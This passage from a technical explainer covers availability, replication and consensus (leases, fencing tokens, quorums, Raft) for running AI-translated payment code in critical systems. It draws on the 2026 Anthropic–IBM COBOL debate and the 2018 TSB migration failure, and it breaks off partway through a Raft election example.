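# Fault-Tolerant Distributed Architectures for Deploying AI-Generated Code in Critical Systems

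## Availability, faults and failures: the terms needed

A fault-tolerant distributed architecture runs a computer service on several networked machines so that the service continues when some of the machines or programs break. The idea is decades old, but some of the programs now come from AI models, which translate old business software into modern languages and write new software from descriptions. *Generated code* is source code (the program text that programmers read) written or translated wholly or mostly by an AI model. For example, a bank is running generated code if it has a model translate a million lines of COBOL, a business language from 1959, into Java and then corrects a few hundred lines by hand. The term does not cover a program whose author accepted only an occasional line suggested by a model.

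A *critical system* is one whose failure can cost lives, large sums of money or an essential public service. The international standards for payment systems are written by two bodies, one of central banks (CPMI) and one of securities regulators (IOSCO). As their *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) restates those standards, critical computers should be working again within two hours of a disruption, and the day's settlement should finish that same day even in extreme circumstances. The FAA's *National Airspace System Requirements Document* (2014) requires safety-critical air traffic control services in the United States to be available at least 99.999% of the time, but "essential" services only 99.9% and routine ones 99%. Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) lists patient monitoring first among the applications that need high availability. Gray, who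 worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, noted that well-run transaction systems of the day reached 99.6% availability. That amounts to a ninety-minute outage about every two weeks, which he thought no hospital patient would find acceptable.

### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual technical definitions of fault, error and failure, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A *fault* is a defect or breakdown, such as a wrong line of code or a dead disk. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault causes. A *failure* is the wrong or missing service that users see.

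In an invented example, a model translating a payments program introduces a fault by replacing decimal amounts with binary floating-point numbers, which cannot hold 0.10 exactly. The fault stays dormant as long as the amounts are ones like 0.25 and 0.50, which the binary format holds exactly. When payments of 0.10 and 0.20 arrive, the total in memory becomes 0.30000000000000004, which is an error. If the program only prints the total to the nearest cent, there is no failure. If it compares the total with the 0.30 that the sender declared for the batch, the two numbers differ and the program fails by rejecting a valid batch, so somebody's wages arrive late.

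A fault therefore does not always lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues define *fault tolerance* as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. Which word applies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a disk stops, the disk has failed, but for the server around it the dead disk is a fault. If the server holds a second copy of the data, the bank's customers notice nothing. A further case, which matters for translated programs, is a program that complies with its specification (the statement of what it must do) but fails its users because the specification left something out. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too.

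### Available, reliable, correct, safe

*Availability* is the fraction of time a service works. *Reliability* is how long it runs without interruption. A service that stops for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time but never runs for a full hour without interruption. Another that runs for a year and then needs two days of repair is far more reliable, but its availability is only about 99.5%. Which is better depends on the use. A web shop can tolerate the one-second gaps, but an aircraft's flight controls probably cannot.

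Avižienis and colleagues define *integrity* as the absence of improper alterations to the system, including its stored data. A bank whose servers answer every request promptly but pay every invoice twice is available in the everyday sense. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an outage, because they define availability as readiness for *correct* service. But a monitoring program that only checks whether the servers respond will record 100% availability. Because an availability figure depends on what the monitoring checks, it is safer to state integrity as a separate requirement.

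*Safety* is an attribute of a whole system, meaning the absence of catastrophic consequences for its users and their surroundings. A railway signal stuck at red is safe but unavailable, because it prevents collisions by stopping all trains. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict. For example, the easiest way to make the signal more available is to let it show green even when it can't confirm that the track is clear, which risks a collision.

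Computer scientists use the word "safety" in a narrower sense when they specify what a program must do. A *safety property* is a guarantee that nothing wrong ever happens, for example "no payment leaves the account twice". Paying twice breaks this property even if nobody comes to harm. A *liveness property* is a guarantee that something required eventually happens, for example "every accepted payment eventually reaches the payee". A server that is switched off satisfies the first guarantee but not the second, so a specification needs both. A log of one double payment is enough to show that the safety property was violated, but no finite log can show a violation of the liveness property, because the payment might still arrive later. In practice, engineers often add a deadline, such as ten seconds, and a log can then show a violation.

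### Putting a number on it

Suppose a service alternates between working and being under repair. The *mean time to failure* (MTTF) is the average length of a working spell, and the *mean time to repair* (MTTR) is the average length of the outage that follows. Over many such cycles the fraction of time the service works is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Gray gives the same formula with MTBF, the mean time between failures, instead of MTTF. The two versions give nearly the same availability when repairs are short compared with periods of operation.

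The example from here on is a payments program that an AI model translated and a bank runs on one server. Its mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and its mean time to repair (MTTR) is 2 hours. Both figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. The program's availability is A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR) = 1,000 / 1,002, or about 0.998. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the service is down for about 17.5 hours, in eight or nine outages.

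Gray's breakdown of a typical outage on a large system of the time, with software written entirely by people, suggests that two hours is a realistic time for a restart. The operator needed three minutes to decide that only a restart would help, and had finished saving a record of the machine's state for later analysis by minute 8. The operating system was back at minute 12 and the database at minute 17. Reconnecting the network of terminals took until minute 70, and users needed until minute 90 to resume their work. Networks today reconnect much faster. Still, restarting the program itself was a small part of the outage, and something similar is likely for any server that has no spare and depends on a person to notice the trouble.

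The formula depends only on the ratio of the two times, so doubling the MTTF has the same effect as halving the MTTR. Either would cut the payments program's yearly downtime to about 8.8 hours, but one is usually easier than the other. To reach 99.999% with two-hour repairs, the server would have to run for nearly 23 years between failures. With a failure every 1,000 hours, repairs would have to average 36 seconds. The last column of the table gives the average repair time needed at that failure rate for each availability level. The yearly downtime figures from 99% to 99.999%, apart from the one for the payments program, agree with Google's *Availability Table* for engineers who run large services.

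| Availability | Downtime in a year | Average repair time needed if the server fails every 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 10 hours |
| 99.8% (the payments program) | 17.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 1 hour |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 99.999999% | 0.3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The bottom row comes from an advertisement for IBM's z17 mainframe, a large computer of the sort many banks use. IBM (2025) claims "eight nines" of availability, or 315 milliseconds of downtime a year. According to the conditions on IBM's product page, the figure is an expected value derived from internal data. For z/OS, the mainframe's main operating system, it describes an installation at three sites, two active and one in reserve for disasters, rather than a single machine. A second version of the claim, for programs on the Red Hat OpenShift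 platform, excludes outages that the application itself causes. For a bank with a newly translated payments program, that exclusion may well be the most important condition, since a bug in the translation could stop payments for a day without affecting the advertised figure.

Stated availability targets in payments are mostly more modest. CPMI-IOSCO surveyed 38 payment systems, securities depositories and similar institutions, and almost all had an availability objective. A large majority of those aimed for at least 99% of operating hours. Because "at least 99%" could include much stricter internal goals, the survey is weak evidence of the availability these institutions achieve.

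Availability measured as a percentage of time can also mislead when a service is only partly down or when its load varies over the day. In such cases, Google recommends counting the share of operations that failed. If the payments program stops for two hours at three in the morning, a few hundred payments may fail. A two-hour outage at noon on payday could affect a large part of the month's wages, but it lowers the percentage by the same amount. Gray remarked that outages usually come at times of peak demand.

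### Replicas, and what happens when one breaks

A *replica* is one of several copies of a program and its data that the operator keeps so that if one fails, the others can continue. *Failover* means moving work from a failed replica to a healthy one. When failover succeeds, users wait only for the switch, not the repair, which is how real services approach the availability levels in the lower rows of the table.

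How hard that is depends on how a replica breaks. A replica with a *crash fault* stops, and the others can detect this because it no longer responds. One with a *Byzantine fault* behaves arbitrarily and may send wrong answers. (The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.) In the payments example, a server with a Byzantine fault might report to the payer's bank that a payment went through and to the payee's bank that it did not. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word for cases like this, where different users see different results, but the broader sense is common in work on replicated systems and more useful here. A server running a wrong translation stays up and responds on time but sends wrong amounts, so to the machines around it the fault is Byzantine. Every other copy of the translation shares the fault, so it could lead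 to a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once.

Designers can try to turn the harder kind of fault into the easier one. Gray advised making each module *fail-fast*, meaning that it checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stops as soon as something looks wrong. Designers can instead assume Byzantine faults from the start. This covers more possible faults, but Avižienis and colleagues warn that it requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, and that the added complexity can make the system less dependable overall.

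Two targets limit the outage time and data loss that a service's owner will accept after a breakdown. The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest tolerable outage. The *RTO* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the time a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. NIST's *RPO* entry defines the *recovery point objective* (RPO) as the point in time to which the owner must recover the data after an outage. Engineers usually express it as a span of time, covering the most data the owner can accept losing. If the payments server copies its records to a second site every fifteen minutes, and its disk dies at 14:10 after a copy at 14:00, ten minutes of payments are lost, including some that customers have already seen confirmed. That arrangement can meet an RPO of fifteen minutes but not an RPO of zero.

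An RTO is a limit on recovery time, while an MTTR is an average. The payments server's MTTR of two hours does not satisfy the two-hour standard for payment systems, because unless every repair takes exactly two hours, some take longer. CPMI-IOSCO found that a few of the institutions covered by the standard aimed for three or four hours instead, and it doubted that some others' plans would really deliver two. A limit and an average can also be far apart. The IBM installation has an RTO of two minutes or less, but a single recovery that took the full two minutes would equal about 380 years of the downtime allowed by its advertised eight nines, so that figure can be met only if such recoveries almost never happen.

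### Bugs that repeat and bugs that vanish

Failover helps against a software fault only if the second replica does not fail in the same way. The usual terms for this distinction come from Gray's report. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, fails every time the program meets the same input. A *Heisenbug*, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, goes away when someone restarts the program and tries again, or even when someone tries to study it. The floating-point fault above is a Bohrbug because 0.10 plus 0.20 gives the same wrong total on every attempt and on every replica. A typical Heisenbug is a *race condition*, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. For example, if two payments from one account arrive within the same millisecond, the program might read the balance for both before it has subtracted either, and a later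 check would find that the books do not add up. A second try succeeds because the timing is slightly different.

Gray conjectured that most faults left in production software disappear when the operation is retried, and checked this against the error logs of a spooler, a program that queues print jobs, on several dozen Tandem systems. The spooler ran as a set of fail-fast processes. When one of them detected a fault, it stopped and a partner retried the operation. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Of 132 software faults, one was a Bohrbug. Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS/XA operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of the cases they handled. This result also supports the conjecture, but less strongly.

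The figure of 131 out of 132 is not a safe estimate for generated code. It comes from one program and covers only faults that the program detected. A double payment that no check catches never triggers a retry. More importantly, Gray limited the conjecture to software that had been through design reviews, several rounds of testing and months or years of use, because that history removes the repeatable bugs. New products did much worse in Gray's data, where about a third of all the failures that customers reported to Tandem came from new hardware or software that still had early bugs to fix. A translated payments program may inherit some of the original's maturity, as far as the translation is faithful. But the faults that the translation adds are new, and on the first day of service they have not been through the period of use that would remove those that make every replica fail in the same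 way.

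## Why a correct translation on one machine is not an available service

Suppose the AI model makes no mistakes, and the bank's new payments program gives the same outputs as the old one for every input. When the server under it breaks, customers still cannot pay anyone. The argument that a correct translation is not enough goes like this:

1. The old service owed its availability to the program, the platform it ran on and the people who operated it, all together.
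2. Translation carries over only the program.
3. A single machine sometimes fails, and sometimes has to stop for maintenance.
4. So even a perfect translation, on one machine, misses the availability that the old service had.

This is mostly right for the core systems of a large bank, but it is too strong as a general rule about old software, and each step needs some correction. Two companies with a lot at stake argued over it in public in February 2026.

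### The dispute of February 2026

According to Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026), organisations put off replacing their COBOL because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. Anthropic says its AI model Claude can read a whole COBOL system, trace which programs depend on the same files, write the missing documentation and then translate one component at a time, so that teams finish in "quarters instead of years". The post gives no example of a finished project.

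IBM, whose mainframes run much of the world's COBOL, responded the same day, 23 February, without naming Anthropic. In *Lost in Translation*, Rob Thomas (2026), head of IBM's software business, wrote that a bank's COBOL runs on a stack of IBM hardware, operating system, databases and transaction software. He credited that stack with allowing one system to process 25 billion encrypted transactions a day with up to eight nines of availability, and wrote that "Translating COBOL does not move any of that." He also pointed out that roughly 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and similar platforms rather than on mainframes.

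Both companies had products to sell. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the programming tool its post recommends, and IBM sells the mainframes and their software. IBM's *What is COBOL modernization?* shows that the company also sells AI tools for updating COBOL systems, watsonx Code Assistant for Z and Bob, and IBM maintains that AI increases the need for mainframes. Matt Brasier, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CIO Dive that a vendor's tools usually lead customers to that vendor's own platform, and gave IBM and Amazon as examples.

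Thomas gives the advertised "eight nines" without the conditions described above. On the product page for its clustering technology, IBM instead promises seven nines, or about three seconds of downtime a year. That figure assumes the use of other IBM products that copy data between storage units and sites. Both figures are expected values, not measurements of the availability customers got.

Anthropic and IBM agree more about the work itself than the headlines suggested. Anthropic leaves the target architecture, integration requirements and performance benchmarks to the customer's engineers. Andrew Wig, in *How AI Helps With Mainframe Modernization's Hardest Problem*, quotes IBM product manager Pete McCaffrey, who estimates that translation is about 10% of the job and the decisions around it. Anthropic also thinks translation is the smaller part, and expects most of the savings to come from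 understanding the code.

Anthropic asks in its post how organisations can modernise without losing reliability and availability, then describes tests which check that the new code "produces identical outputs". These tests check *functional equivalence*, meaning that the translated program gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. They don't measure *non-functional requirements*, such as how fast the service answers, how many customers it can serve at once and how soon it recovers from a breakdown. Anthropic's performance benchmarks would cover speed, but matching the original on a million test payments doesn't show what happens when the server loses power during a payment.

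### How much of the availability came from the platform

Thomas writes that the platform gives the same guarantees whether the program is in COBOL or Java. But Mark Brooks, who has worked for nearly forty years on Parallel Sysplex, IBM's technology for clustering mainframes, has seen installations with equally good clusters "have wildly different availability outcomes", according to *Achieving High Availability with Parallel Sysplex*, from the mainframe users' association SHARE. The oldest running cluster Brooks knows of had been up since October 2002, more than 21 years, but Brooks adds that this describes the infrastructure and not the business services on it. If an application can run on only one machine in the cluster, and nobody can move it, the service is down whenever the application is down.

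Other IBM material supports this. The abstract of a conference talk, IBM's *Parallel Sysplex* (2015), acknowledges that installations with highly redundant equipment have had significant outages. An older set of slides, IBM (2004), reproduces a Gartner breakdown of unplanned outages in which 40% came from applications, 40% from "process" (presumably mistakes in running the system), and only 10% each from hardware and operating systems. These figures are more than twenty years old, and the slides do not explain how Gartner got them, so they give a rough impression at most.

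So the old system's availability came from program, platform and operations together, which counts against IBM's position as well as Anthropic's. A bank that runs its mainframe badly, or whose programs cannot move between machines, has less to lose by leaving than Thomas implies. A well-run bank would lose its operators' practised recovery procedures as well as the platform, and the operators would have to learn new ones.

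### What the mainframe did for the program

Four services matter most for a payments program.

The first is the cluster. According to IBM's *Parallel Sysplex principles*, Parallel Sysplex joins up to 32 z/OS systems so that they behave as a single computer. Since 1994 it has included a *coupling facility*, a shared unit through which the systems coordinate their access to common data. IBM's *Mainframe concepts* explains that every server can reach all the data and that any application that has copies can run on any server. When one machine stops, the others take over its work. To replace this, a bank needs at least two servers, something that sends each request to a healthy one, and replicated data that survives the loss of either (see the next section). It may also have to change the program. For example, if the translated code keeps the day's running total in a file on its own server, a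 second server cannot take over correctly.

Transactions are a less visible service. A transfer of £100 subtracts the money from the payer's account and then adds it to the payee's. Mainframe programs usually run under CICS or IMS, systems that treat these two steps as one *transaction*, which either completes fully or has no effect. If the program crashes after the subtraction, CICS undoes it. The COBOL source may contain no instruction to do this, because CICS makes the changes permanent when the program ends normally and otherwise reverses them. Java's standard database interface makes each change permanent immediately unless the programmer turns that setting off. A line-by-line translation could therefore pass every comparison of outputs and then lose £100 the first time the server crashes between the two steps. Replacing this service requires a database that can undo changes, plus code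 or a framework that marks where each transaction begins and ends. If the two accounts are in different databases, the bank also needs a procedure that commits both changes or neither.

Banks do much of their work in overnight *batch jobs*, which process a large file of records in one run. Suppose a job that adds interest to three million accounts stops after two million. If an operator reruns it from the beginning, two million accounts receive the interest twice. Restoring the previous night's backup first avoids this, but the job may then not finish before the branches open. Mainframe jobs commonly save checkpoints so that operators can restart from the last one. The order of the steps, and often the restart instructions, are written in a separate language called JCL (job control language), not in the COBOL. A replacement therefore needs a scheduler and a program that saves each checkpoint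 in the same transaction as the account updates it covers, so that neither is saved without the other.

The last service is exact decimal arithmetic. COBOL programmers declare how many decimal places an amount has, and IBM's mainframes have built-in instructions for calculating with such numbers. Java also has an exact decimal type, so a translation can avoid the floating-point errors described earlier. Matching COBOL's rounding is harder. COBOL cuts off surplus digits unless the programmer specifies rounding, so a fee of 0.125 becomes 0.12 and a fee of 0.375 becomes 0.37. In Java, the programmer has to specify the rounding rule. Under "half-even" rounding, which is common in finance, 0.125 also becomes 0.12 but 0.375 becomes 0.38, so a tester who tried only the smaller fee would see no difference.

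Decimal arithmetic is the easiest of these services to check because a wrong digit eventually shows up in an output. Ordinary comparisons of old and new outputs won't reveal a missing rollback or checkpoint, which shows up only when something fails.

Some translation tools carry over more than the program. ITPro's *‘You need those experts to even define what these transformations are’* reports that AWS Transform, a tool sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also takes in JCL and systems such as CICS and the database Db2. It reads the mainframe's activity logs, and customers can compare the speed of the migrated programs with the old records. A tool like this can carry over the order of batch steps and the points where a program calls CICS, but something still has to do what CICS did when the call arrives. Matt Whitbourne of BMC asked Wig, "how are you reproducing that?" BMC sells mainframe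 software, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the question is fair and the answer is different for every system.

### How far one machine can go

Operators have to stop machines even when nothing is wrong with them. In the Gartner figures on IBM's 2004 slides, 90% of outages were planned, and database backups caused about half of those. Databases can now be backed up while they run, so that share must be much lower today, but many security updates still require a restart.

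Suppose the payments program is translated perfectly and never fails, but its server restarts for ten minutes every month to install updates and breaks down for four hours once a year. These figures are invented but ordinary. They add up to six hours of downtime a year, or 99.93% availability, which meets a target of 99.9% but misses 99.99% by a wide margin. No improvement in the translation would change this. A more expensive machine with spare parts inside, such as a mainframe, would do better. But IBM assumes a cluster when it promises seven nines (99.99999%), so it evidently doesn't expect one machine to get there.

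Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on the program's availability target, and many programs have a modest one. If a program that prints quarterly reports is down for an afternoon, someone can run it in the evening. By Thomas's own figure, 40% of COBOL does not run on a mainframe, so it has no Parallel Sysplex to lose. Where such a program already runs on one server, a correct translation on another server is about as available as the original.

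Restarting quickly may also be enough. Brooks advises owners to set what amounts to an RTO and design for it. In Brooks's experience, restoring service in under fifteen minutes probably requires automation, because people are slower than that, and restoring it in under a couple of minutes probably requires running several copies of the application at once. Going by the repair times in the table above, an automatic restart could bring the payments program to 99.99% but probably not to 99.999%. With a fast restart, the bank doesn't have to run two copies of the program at once, but it still needs a second machine, because if the first one fails, the program must restart on another that also has the data.

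Managed cloud databases are the strongest objection to the argument. A bank can rent a database that the cloud company replicates and repairs. Amazon's Aurora, for example, keeps six copies of the data across three separate groups of data centres and can switch to a standby automatically. The translated program can then run on two ordinary servers that store no data themselves. Most of the hard engineering is in the database, which the bank doesn't have to build. Thomas asserts that no other distributed environment has matched the mainframe, but doesn't compare the mainframe with a service of this kind.

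The bank can't rent a program that behaves well when the database switches over. Suppose the connection breaks just after the program has sent a payment to be stored. The program has no way to determine whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may not pay at all. The usual remedy is to give every payment a unique number and have the database reject any number it has already recorded. COBOL that relied on CICS may contain nothing like this, and then a faithful translation won't either. So a narrower version of the argument still holds. For a service with a strict availability target, somebody has to supply the redundancy and make the program work with it, and functional equivalence is not evidence that either has been done.

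### What companies report about their migrations

The published results are mostly counts of lines of code. Morgan Stanley told CIO Dive that it had used its in-house tool, DevGen.AI, to modernise more than 17 million lines of COBOL, Natural and Perl into languages such as Java and Python. It reported saving more than a million hours of manual coding. Toyota Motor North America used AWS Transform to convert more than 40 million lines of COBOL to Java. North Carolina's motor vehicle agency is paying $84.8 million to replace five COBOL systems with one cloud platform, including data migration and staff training.

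These numbers are good evidence that companies can now convert very large quantities of old code, but they don't measure availability. CIO Dive gives no outage record before or after any of the projects, and does not report how many of the converted lines are in daily use, how critical those programs are, or what platform work is excluded from the hours saved. Asa Kalavade, who runs AWS Transform, acknowledged one of these gaps, telling ITPro that customers had finished some workloads but "it's not like they finished their entire mainframe project".

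Sceptics also rely on weak evidence. Gartner forecast in June that more than 70% of the mainframe migrations begun in 2026 would fail because technology leaders overestimate what generative AI can do for them. That is a prediction, and CIO Dive does not report what Gartner counts as failure, which could be anything from a long outage to an overspent budget. Mark Sigler of BMC, who has 45 years of experience with mainframes, told Wig he had yet to see a really large application go all the way through modernisation with AI. BMC profits when customers stay on mainframes, and remarks like Sigler's go out of date quickly because the tools are improving fast.

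### TSB, April 2018: correct balances that customers could not reach

The best-documented failure of this general type happened when TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new banking platform. The move did not involve AI-written code or code translation. TSB had been renting its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had an IT subsidiary, SABIS, build a British version of Sabadell's own platform, and TSB moved most of its operations and data to it over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

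TSB (2019) says that every account transferred "to the penny", and both of its regulators accept that the data migration succeeded. But the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British firms treat their customers, reports that only about 10% of logins to internet banking worked on the Monday. Among customers who did get in, 59% of attempted payments by internet banking and 48% of those on the mobile app failed. Customers who telephoned instead waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. TSB did not get back to normal until December. It received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in redress and, according to the Bank of England, £48.65 million in fines. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, puts the total cost to the bank at £366 million.

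The new software had faults of its own, so TSB is an imperfect example for this argument. The FCA lists problems of coding and capacity as well as configuration. Part of the platform used far too much memory, and a mistake in setting up the telephone system left TSB with about a quarter of its planned lines. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board hired to investigate, counted 4,424 open defects on the day of the launch. TSB counted 4,396 but maintained that only 98 of them were related to the migration. Slaughter and May replied that TSB had arrived at 98 by leaving out major categories.

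One cause still stands out, and it lay in the redundancy itself. TSB had two data centres that were both meant to serve customers at once, an arrangement called *active-active*. A device called a load balancer sent each customer to one of them, and if one centre failed, the other could serve everybody. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, explains what went wrong. After a customer logged in at one centre, the load balancer sometimes sent the next request to the other, which had no record of the login, so the customer saw a message such as "your session has expired". Suppliers had also misconfigured the component that checks logins, which made matters worse. The session fault could not have occurred with a single data centre. TSB had two centres so that each could take over from the other,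 and the fault reduced that ability as well.

TSB ran the performance test of its digital channels, which simulated large numbers of customers using the app and internet banking together, in only one of its two data centres. Accounts of the affair often say that TSB tested only one centre, and the PRA's summary comes close to that, but the PRA's detailed findings show that disaster recovery tests included failover between the two. TSB's cash machines and public website were also already running from both. The testing therefore covered the failure of a centre and heavy load, but not heavy load spread over both centres, which was the normal condition from the first evening.

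TSB had planned to test both data centres under load. Its testing forum decided on 28 February 2018 to keep to that plan, but TSB then accepted a counter-proposal from SABIS, informally and without a written record. Because TSB did not have the separate test environment that the contract had provided for, a full test would have taken the cash machines out of service for three or four hours. TSB's engineers also reasoned that if one centre could bear the load, two would bear it easily. That reasoning holds for capacity but not for routing, because no one can be sent to the wrong centre when only one is being tested. The public website also provided little evidence that routing worked, since visitors do not log in to it.

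The final 65-page test report mentioned that the tests had used half the installed capacity, and gave this as a reason to expect better performance in live operation. When the heads of the business departments declared themselves ready, they relied on a two-page summary that did not point out any risk. The FCA thinks the missing test would likely have found the problem with the data centres, while the PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the faults. The FCA's view seems more plausible for the misrouted logins, since they began within hours of real customers using both centres.

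## Replication and failover: how a service survives the loss of a machine

TSB wanted both its data centres to serve customers at the same time. In a simpler arrangement, one server, the *primary*, does all the work, and a second, the *standby*, is ready to replace it. The primary sends the standby every change to its data. In the running example, the bank installs the translated payments program on both servers, but only the primary takes payments.

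### Primary and standby

To detect a crash, the standby listens for *heartbeats*, short messages that the primary sends every second or so. If none arrives within a set time, called the *timeout*, the standby takes over.

A standby cannot tell from missing heartbeats whether the primary has lost power, is overloaded, or is sending messages that the network drops, so a timeout is only a guess that the primary has failed. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives examples of long silences from machines that had not crashed. Java programs sometimes pause for *garbage collection*, which reclaims unused memory, and some of these pauses have lasted minutes. In an incident at the code-hosting site GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. A standby with a ten-second timeout would have replaced a live primary in both cases. COBOL programs normally have no garbage collector,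 so translating one into Java adds a kind of pause that the original never had. A five-minute timeout would avoid most false alarms, but the payments program's server crashes eight or nine times a year, so customers would wait a total of about 44 minutes a year for the timeout to expire.

If the standby takes over while the primary is still running, both act as the primary, a condition called *split brain*. On the first of the month, both servers would carry out the standing orders, and a landlord would receive the rent twice. Each server would also accept new payments missing from the other's records, and someone would later have to reconcile the two sets of accounts.

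Engineers usually prevent this with a *lease*, a permission to act as primary that expires unless its holder renews it. A separate lock service grants the lease to one server at a time. If the primary crashes, the lease expires after, say, ten seconds, and the standby can then obtain it. If the primary is still running but the network has cut it off from the lock service, it cannot renew the lease and has to stop work when the lease expires.

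However, a paused program can't stop on time. In Kleppmann's example, the first server obtains the lease and then pauses. The lease expires, and a second server obtains it and starts writing data. The first server then resumes where it left off and sends its own write. Checking the lease just before each write does not help, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

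The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lease. If the first server holds token 33 and the second holds 34, each sends its token with every write, and the storage rejects writes marked 33 once it has received one marked 34. The etcd project, whose data store often serves as a lock service, publishes a small program that reproduces both the problem and the remedy. The remedy works only if the receiver checks the tokens. The bank's own database can do this, but an outside clearing house probably can't, so payments that leave the bank need another safeguard.

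The lock service must also survive crashes without granting the same lease twice. Kleppmann criticised Redlock, an algorithm that grants a lease when a majority of five servers agree, because it depends on the servers' clocks. If one clock jumps forward, that server releases the lease early, and two clients can each end up with a majority. Redlock's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusion that any lock that correctness depends on needs a proper consensus protocol.

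### Synchronous and asynchronous copies

With *synchronous* copying, the primary confirms a payment only after the standby has also stored it. With *asynchronous* copying, the primary confirms the payment immediately and sends it to the standby afterwards. If a service handles 50 payments a second and an asynchronous primary dies with two seconds of changes unsent, the standby that replaces it will lack 100 payments that customers have already seen confirmed.

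Synchronous copying loses no payments, but it makes each one slower. Between two sites 500 km apart, the round trip through optical fibre adds at least about 5 milliseconds. A standby failure causes a bigger problem. If the primary stops accepting payments until the standby returns, the service is down whenever either server fails. In the running example, that means about 35 hours a year, twice as long as with one server. If the primary continues alone, another crash could lose payments, so the RPO is no longer zero.

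| Arrangement | RPO | What the RTO has to cover | When one copy is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Finding a machine, restoring the data, restarting | Payments continue, and the possible loss grows |
| Asynchronous standby | The delay in copying, often seconds | Timeout, expiry of the lease, switch | Payments continue, and the possible loss grows |
| Synchronous standby | Zero | Timeout, expiry of the lease, switch | Payments stop, or continue without a second copy |
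| Three replicas, two of which must store each payment | Zero | Timeout, election of a new leader | Payments continue, still with two copies |

Adding a third server, as in the last row, avoids the dilemma. The *quorum* is the number of replicas that must agree before an operation counts as done, which is two in this case.

### State machine replication and quorums

The servers can copy the commands that change the data instead of copying the changed data. In *state machine replication*, every replica runs the same program from the same starting state and receives the same commands in the same order. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, requires the program's outputs to depend only on the sequence of commands, and not on the time or anything else happening in the system. Replicas that meet this condition hold the same balances. The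 system must also deliver every command to every working replica in the same order.

The number of replicas a service needs depends on how many may be faulty at once. If up to *f* of *n* replicas may be faulty, the service can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, since the faulty ones may never answer. Any two groups of *n* − *f* replicas share at least *n* − 2*f* members.

If faulty replicas only crash, any two groups need just one member in common. When one group has stored the latest payment and a new leader later consults another, the replica that belongs to both passes the payment on. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least 1, and the smallest sufficient *n* is 2*f* + 1. Liskov (2010) explains in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that fewer replicas would not be enough, because the *f* replicas that did not answer may only be slow, and *f* of those that did answer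 may crash a moment later. At least *f* + 1 replicas besides the silent *f* must therefore have stored the payment. Schneider notes that *f* + 1 replicas would be enough if a crashed replica could always be told from a slow one, but timeouts can't reliably distinguish them, so tolerating one crash takes three servers instead of two.

With Byzantine faults, up to *f* of the replicas shared by two quorums may misreport what they stored. The overlap must therefore contain at least *f* + 1 replicas, so that at least one is not faulty. Since the overlap can be as small as *n* − 2*f*, this requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Tolerating one Byzantine fault takes four replicas, with three in each quorum.

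Castro and Liskov designed the best-known practical protocol for Byzantine faults. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a summary of their work, quotes their warning that the protocol "cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas", such as a mistake in a shared translation.

### Raft, step by step

A *consensus protocol* lets replicas agree on one order of operations despite failures. Paxos is the classic example. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, an alternative designed to be easier to learn. Of the 43 students tested, 33 did better on questions about Raft than on questions about Paxos. Databases such as MongoDB and CockroachDB now use Raft or a variant of it.

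Suppose the bank runs the payments program on five servers, A to E. Raft divides time into numbered *terms*, each with at most one *leader*. Clients send commands to the leader, which keeps them in a numbered list called the *log*. The other servers, called *followers*, copy that log. Term numbers work much like fencing tokens. Every message between servers carries the sender's term, and a leader steps down if it receives a term higher than its own.

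A is the leader in term 4, and its log has 100 entries when a new payment arrives.

1. A adds the payment to its log as entry 101 and marks it with term 4.
2. A sends the entry to the other four servers, along with the number and term of the entry before it.
3. Each follower checks whether its own entry 100 has the same term. If so, it stores entry 101 on disk and acknowledges it. If not, it refuses.
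4. When two followers have acknowledged the entry, three of the five servers hold it and it is *committed*. A executes the payment and tells the customer that it went through.
5. A's next message informs the followers that entry 101 is committed, and they execute the payment too.

Now A crashes. B and C have stored entry 101, but D's log ends at entry 100, and E's ends at 98 because of a slow connection. Each follower waits a random 150 to 300 milliseconds after the last heartbeat before it stands for election. D's time runs out first, so D starts term 5, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.

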